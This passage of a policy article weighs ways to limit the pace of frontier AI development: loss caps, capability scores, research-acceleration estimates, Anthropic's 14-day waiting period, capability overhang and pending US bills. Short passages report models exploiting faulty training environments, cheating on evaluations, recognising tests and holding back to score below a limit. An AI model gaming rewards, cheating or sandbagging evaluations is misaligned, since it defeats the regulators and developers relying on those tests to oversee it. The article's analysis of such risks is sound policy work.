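Kaplan also thinks this shift would make AI less safe. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and according to 凤凰网, the company has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. In a faulty environment, a model can earn a high score without doing the task as intended, so training reinforces whatever shortcut it used.

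The company's automated misalignment scores offer some indirect support. IT之家 reports that they fell as the base models grew, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. If larger base models lead to better behaviour, a rule that keeps them small could do harm. But the comparison covers only four models, and none was a small model with extra reinforcement learning, the kind a cap would encourage. Kaplan acknowledges that models' growing awareness of tests complicates the result, since a model may behave better because it recognises the test.

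The objection is strongest against a limit on loss alone, but Pachocki also mentioned "other measurements". Larsen and colleagues consider the proposal incomplete but still worth adopting, because companies that accept one limit could later add others for post-training.

### Late and understated scores

Tests of a finished model do reflect the gains from reinforcement learning, but the results come after the developer has paid for the whole training run and holds a model that someone could steal. Its staff may already be using early versions by then. A developer that monitors loss during pretraining can stop halfway through. Amodei's waiting period would solve part of this problem, because testers could measure a new model before anyone used it to build the next one.

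A tester can understate a finished model's ability by giving it a poor prompt or little time to reason, which takes even less skill than spoiling its predictions. A limit would therefore have to specify test settings such as the prompt and the reasoning time.

Scoring rules that work for tracking AI capability can also be wrong for limiting it. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which greatly lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. The lower figure makes sense for a buyer, but under a cap, a model that cheated often would get a low score and pass. A cautious regulator would use the highest plausible estimate, which would give developers a reason to reduce cheating.

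Pachocki expects future models to become more aware of when people are testing them, and current methods of checking their alignment to work less well. A model that holds back during tests could score below a limit that its actual capability exceeds, even if no one at the company intended this.

Uncertainty in the estimates also makes a limit stricter in practice. The 90% intervals for the best models on the public ECI extend about three points either way. If the limit were 170, a regulator who wanted to be 95% sure that a model was below it would have to reject any model with an estimate above about 167. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, that margin would set a developer back by between two and three months of progress. The margin may grow, since Kinniment and colleagues warn that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

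### Measuring AI's contribution to research

If the danger is that AI will build better AI faster than people can supervise it, the most direct limit would be on how much AI speeds up research. But that speedup is also the hardest thing to measure. Some METR staff spent months investigating it at Anthropic with unusually deep access. They estimated that progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times, as thezvi reports.

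Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the report and Anthropic's safety policy that the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", a doubling of the pace of progress caused by AI. The interval for the speedup, 1.3 to 3, is too wide to show whether the pace has doubled. Even if it has, AI may not have caused all of the increase. If 60% of a doubling came from AI, AI alone would have made progress 1.6 times as fast. A company could therefore defend either conclusion about the threshold, depending on whether it wanted to stop or continue.

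Outsiders also depend heavily on what the company shows them. The estimated acceleration was about 1.7-fold in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 and rose to about 1.9-fold when recent internal models were included. Anthropic removed METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks from the published report, so readers can't judge for themselves whether the acceleration will last.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that a proposed federal framework relied on metrics for recursive self-improvement that didn't exist yet. METR has since shown that an estimate is possible, but producing it took months of access to a single company, and a regulator would need an estimate for every developer.

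### Waiting instead of measuring

A waiting period avoids most of these problems because anyone can count days. Anthropic has adopted a short one, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* explains. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Alignment, security and safety research are exempt.

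Suppose a company needs 90 days to produce each new model and can't start on the next until it may use the last. The wait would then slow it as follows:

| Wait | Time per model | Reduction in pace |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 days | – |
| 14 days | 104 days | 13% |
| 60 days | 150 days | 40% |
| 90 days | 180 days | 50% |

The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during the wait. If the new model is only slightly better at research, they would lose very little.

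Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety research. Outsiders also can't verify that Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run from November to January, since they neither saw the original date nor will see the run begin. There is some evidence for the delay, because Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in a filing on 26 October, where a false statement would carry legal risk. To address the general problem, Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, whom he compares to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Evaluators with access to usage logs could check whether staff were keeping to the 14 days.

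This rule still depends on measurement because it applies only to models that advance the frontier. A developer could divide one large improvement into five small updates and claim that none of them advanced the frontier. To prevent this, evaluators would need a capability scale reliable enough to add up the small gains.

### Progress that builds up behind a limit

Researchers can keep finding better training methods while a limit stops them from training better models. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) lists this among the problems Anthropic sees in a cap on pretraining, and Larsen and colleagues call the unused progress an overhang. If the limit ended, or one company broke it, capabilities could jump most of the way back to the old trend. Rivals could also steal the unused methods while the limit holds.

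OpenAI's figures allow a rough estimate of the later jump. Its best internal model has a loss of about 0.73. If a limit held the loss there for six months while research continued at the 2026 rate of 0.156 a year, the unused progress would amount to 0.078. The next model could then go straight to about 0.65, skipping the whole range from 0.68 to 0.70 where Pachocki expects surprises. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, since part of the 2026 rate came from larger training runs, which the limit would rule out. Larsen and colleagues also point out that a later jump does net harm only if it outweighs the time gained. They would support the proposal much more strongly if it also limited research on pretraining methods.

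Limiting inputs would slow capability research directly. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want to restrict the computing power that companies spend on making models more capable. The definition of capability research has to work even when companies relabel projects, so Westover and Sheffield would rather include some harmless activity than miss some that matters. Counting all of a company's work would be simplest, but it would remove the incentive to shift computing power to safety.

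Better methods would gradually weaken this limit too. If the computing power needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a developer that lost half its computing power could make up for the loss in about four and a half months. It would probably take longer, because researchers need computing power for the experiments that lead to better methods.

Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work closely. The current gap is about 7 or 8 points on the ECI, while the uncertainty interval for a single leading model is about six points wide. Even a better measurement might not settle how much democracies can slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel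 Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer.

### Has any developer accepted a number?

OpenAI's proposal drew support in principle. Altman hopes the industry will agree on common limits. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman committed his company to publishing its pretraining progress on a shared test, and Cotra called perplexity a natural metric for limits in many pacing schemes, according to thezvi. Her colleague Tenobrus was less sure it was the right one. Google DeepMind researchers warned that low loss doesn't guarantee accuracy, but that matters less for setting limits than for choosing a model to buy, because an inaccurate model can still be dangerous.

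thezvi had complained that Anthropic preferred capability tests but hadn't named one. He also thought securities law might keep the newly listed company from publishing its losses before 14 December. It published them ten days earlier, so the legal risk was evidently bearable.

Despite this support, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have not announced any loss or capability score that they will refuse to pass. Anthropic's 14-day figure limits time rather than capability. In the prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic also told investors that Amodei's call for pacing "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Elon Musk, who leads xAI, replied to the September essay with only "Dario is right".

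Part of the reason may be that supporters don't yet know what they would be agreeing to. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) argues that nobody knows what pacing means in practice, and warns that policymakers will pick a flawed version if no one works out a better one. Boaz Barak of OpenAI thinks keeping humans in control would require a cap on the rate of progress, but according to *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz), Barak doesn't know a good way to set one.

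### Where the law stands

Lawmakers have so far used training compute as their measure. California's SB 53 requires developers above a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to do things such as publish safety plans, but it doesn't limit how capable their models may become. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said on 4 December that this threshold alone would miss some capable models, and that it had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* adds that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June, although this could bring more of its own models under regulation. A fixed threshold in a law can evidently become outdated within a year or two.

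No US federal law limits the pace of AI development. In December 2026, Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* described three major proposals in Congress: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and Schiff's bill would require approval before an advanced model's release. ChinaTalk points out that delaying releases isn't the same as pacing development, because a company can keep improving its models internally. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further, and Mowshowitz (2026) supports this position in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

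Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further and permanently ban superintelligent AI. Their ban, like Altman and Brockman's flexible limits, requires a way to compare AI with people. The result depends on which ability is compared, since the best models are probably better than experts at some things and worse at others.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closest to a legal limit on pace. It would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Unless Congress writes a measure into the final text, regulators would have to choose one, and their choice could determine whether a developer complies. If a rule had forbidden developers to speed up in 2026, OpenAI would have broken it as measured by its pretraining loss, which fell about seven times as fast as before, but would have had little trouble complying as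 measured by the ECI.

Most of the draft's provisions would take effect after 18 months. At the recent rate, the best ECI score would rise by 21 points in that time, slightly more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A ceiling that looked high when Congress passed the law could be below the best models' scores by the time it took effect.
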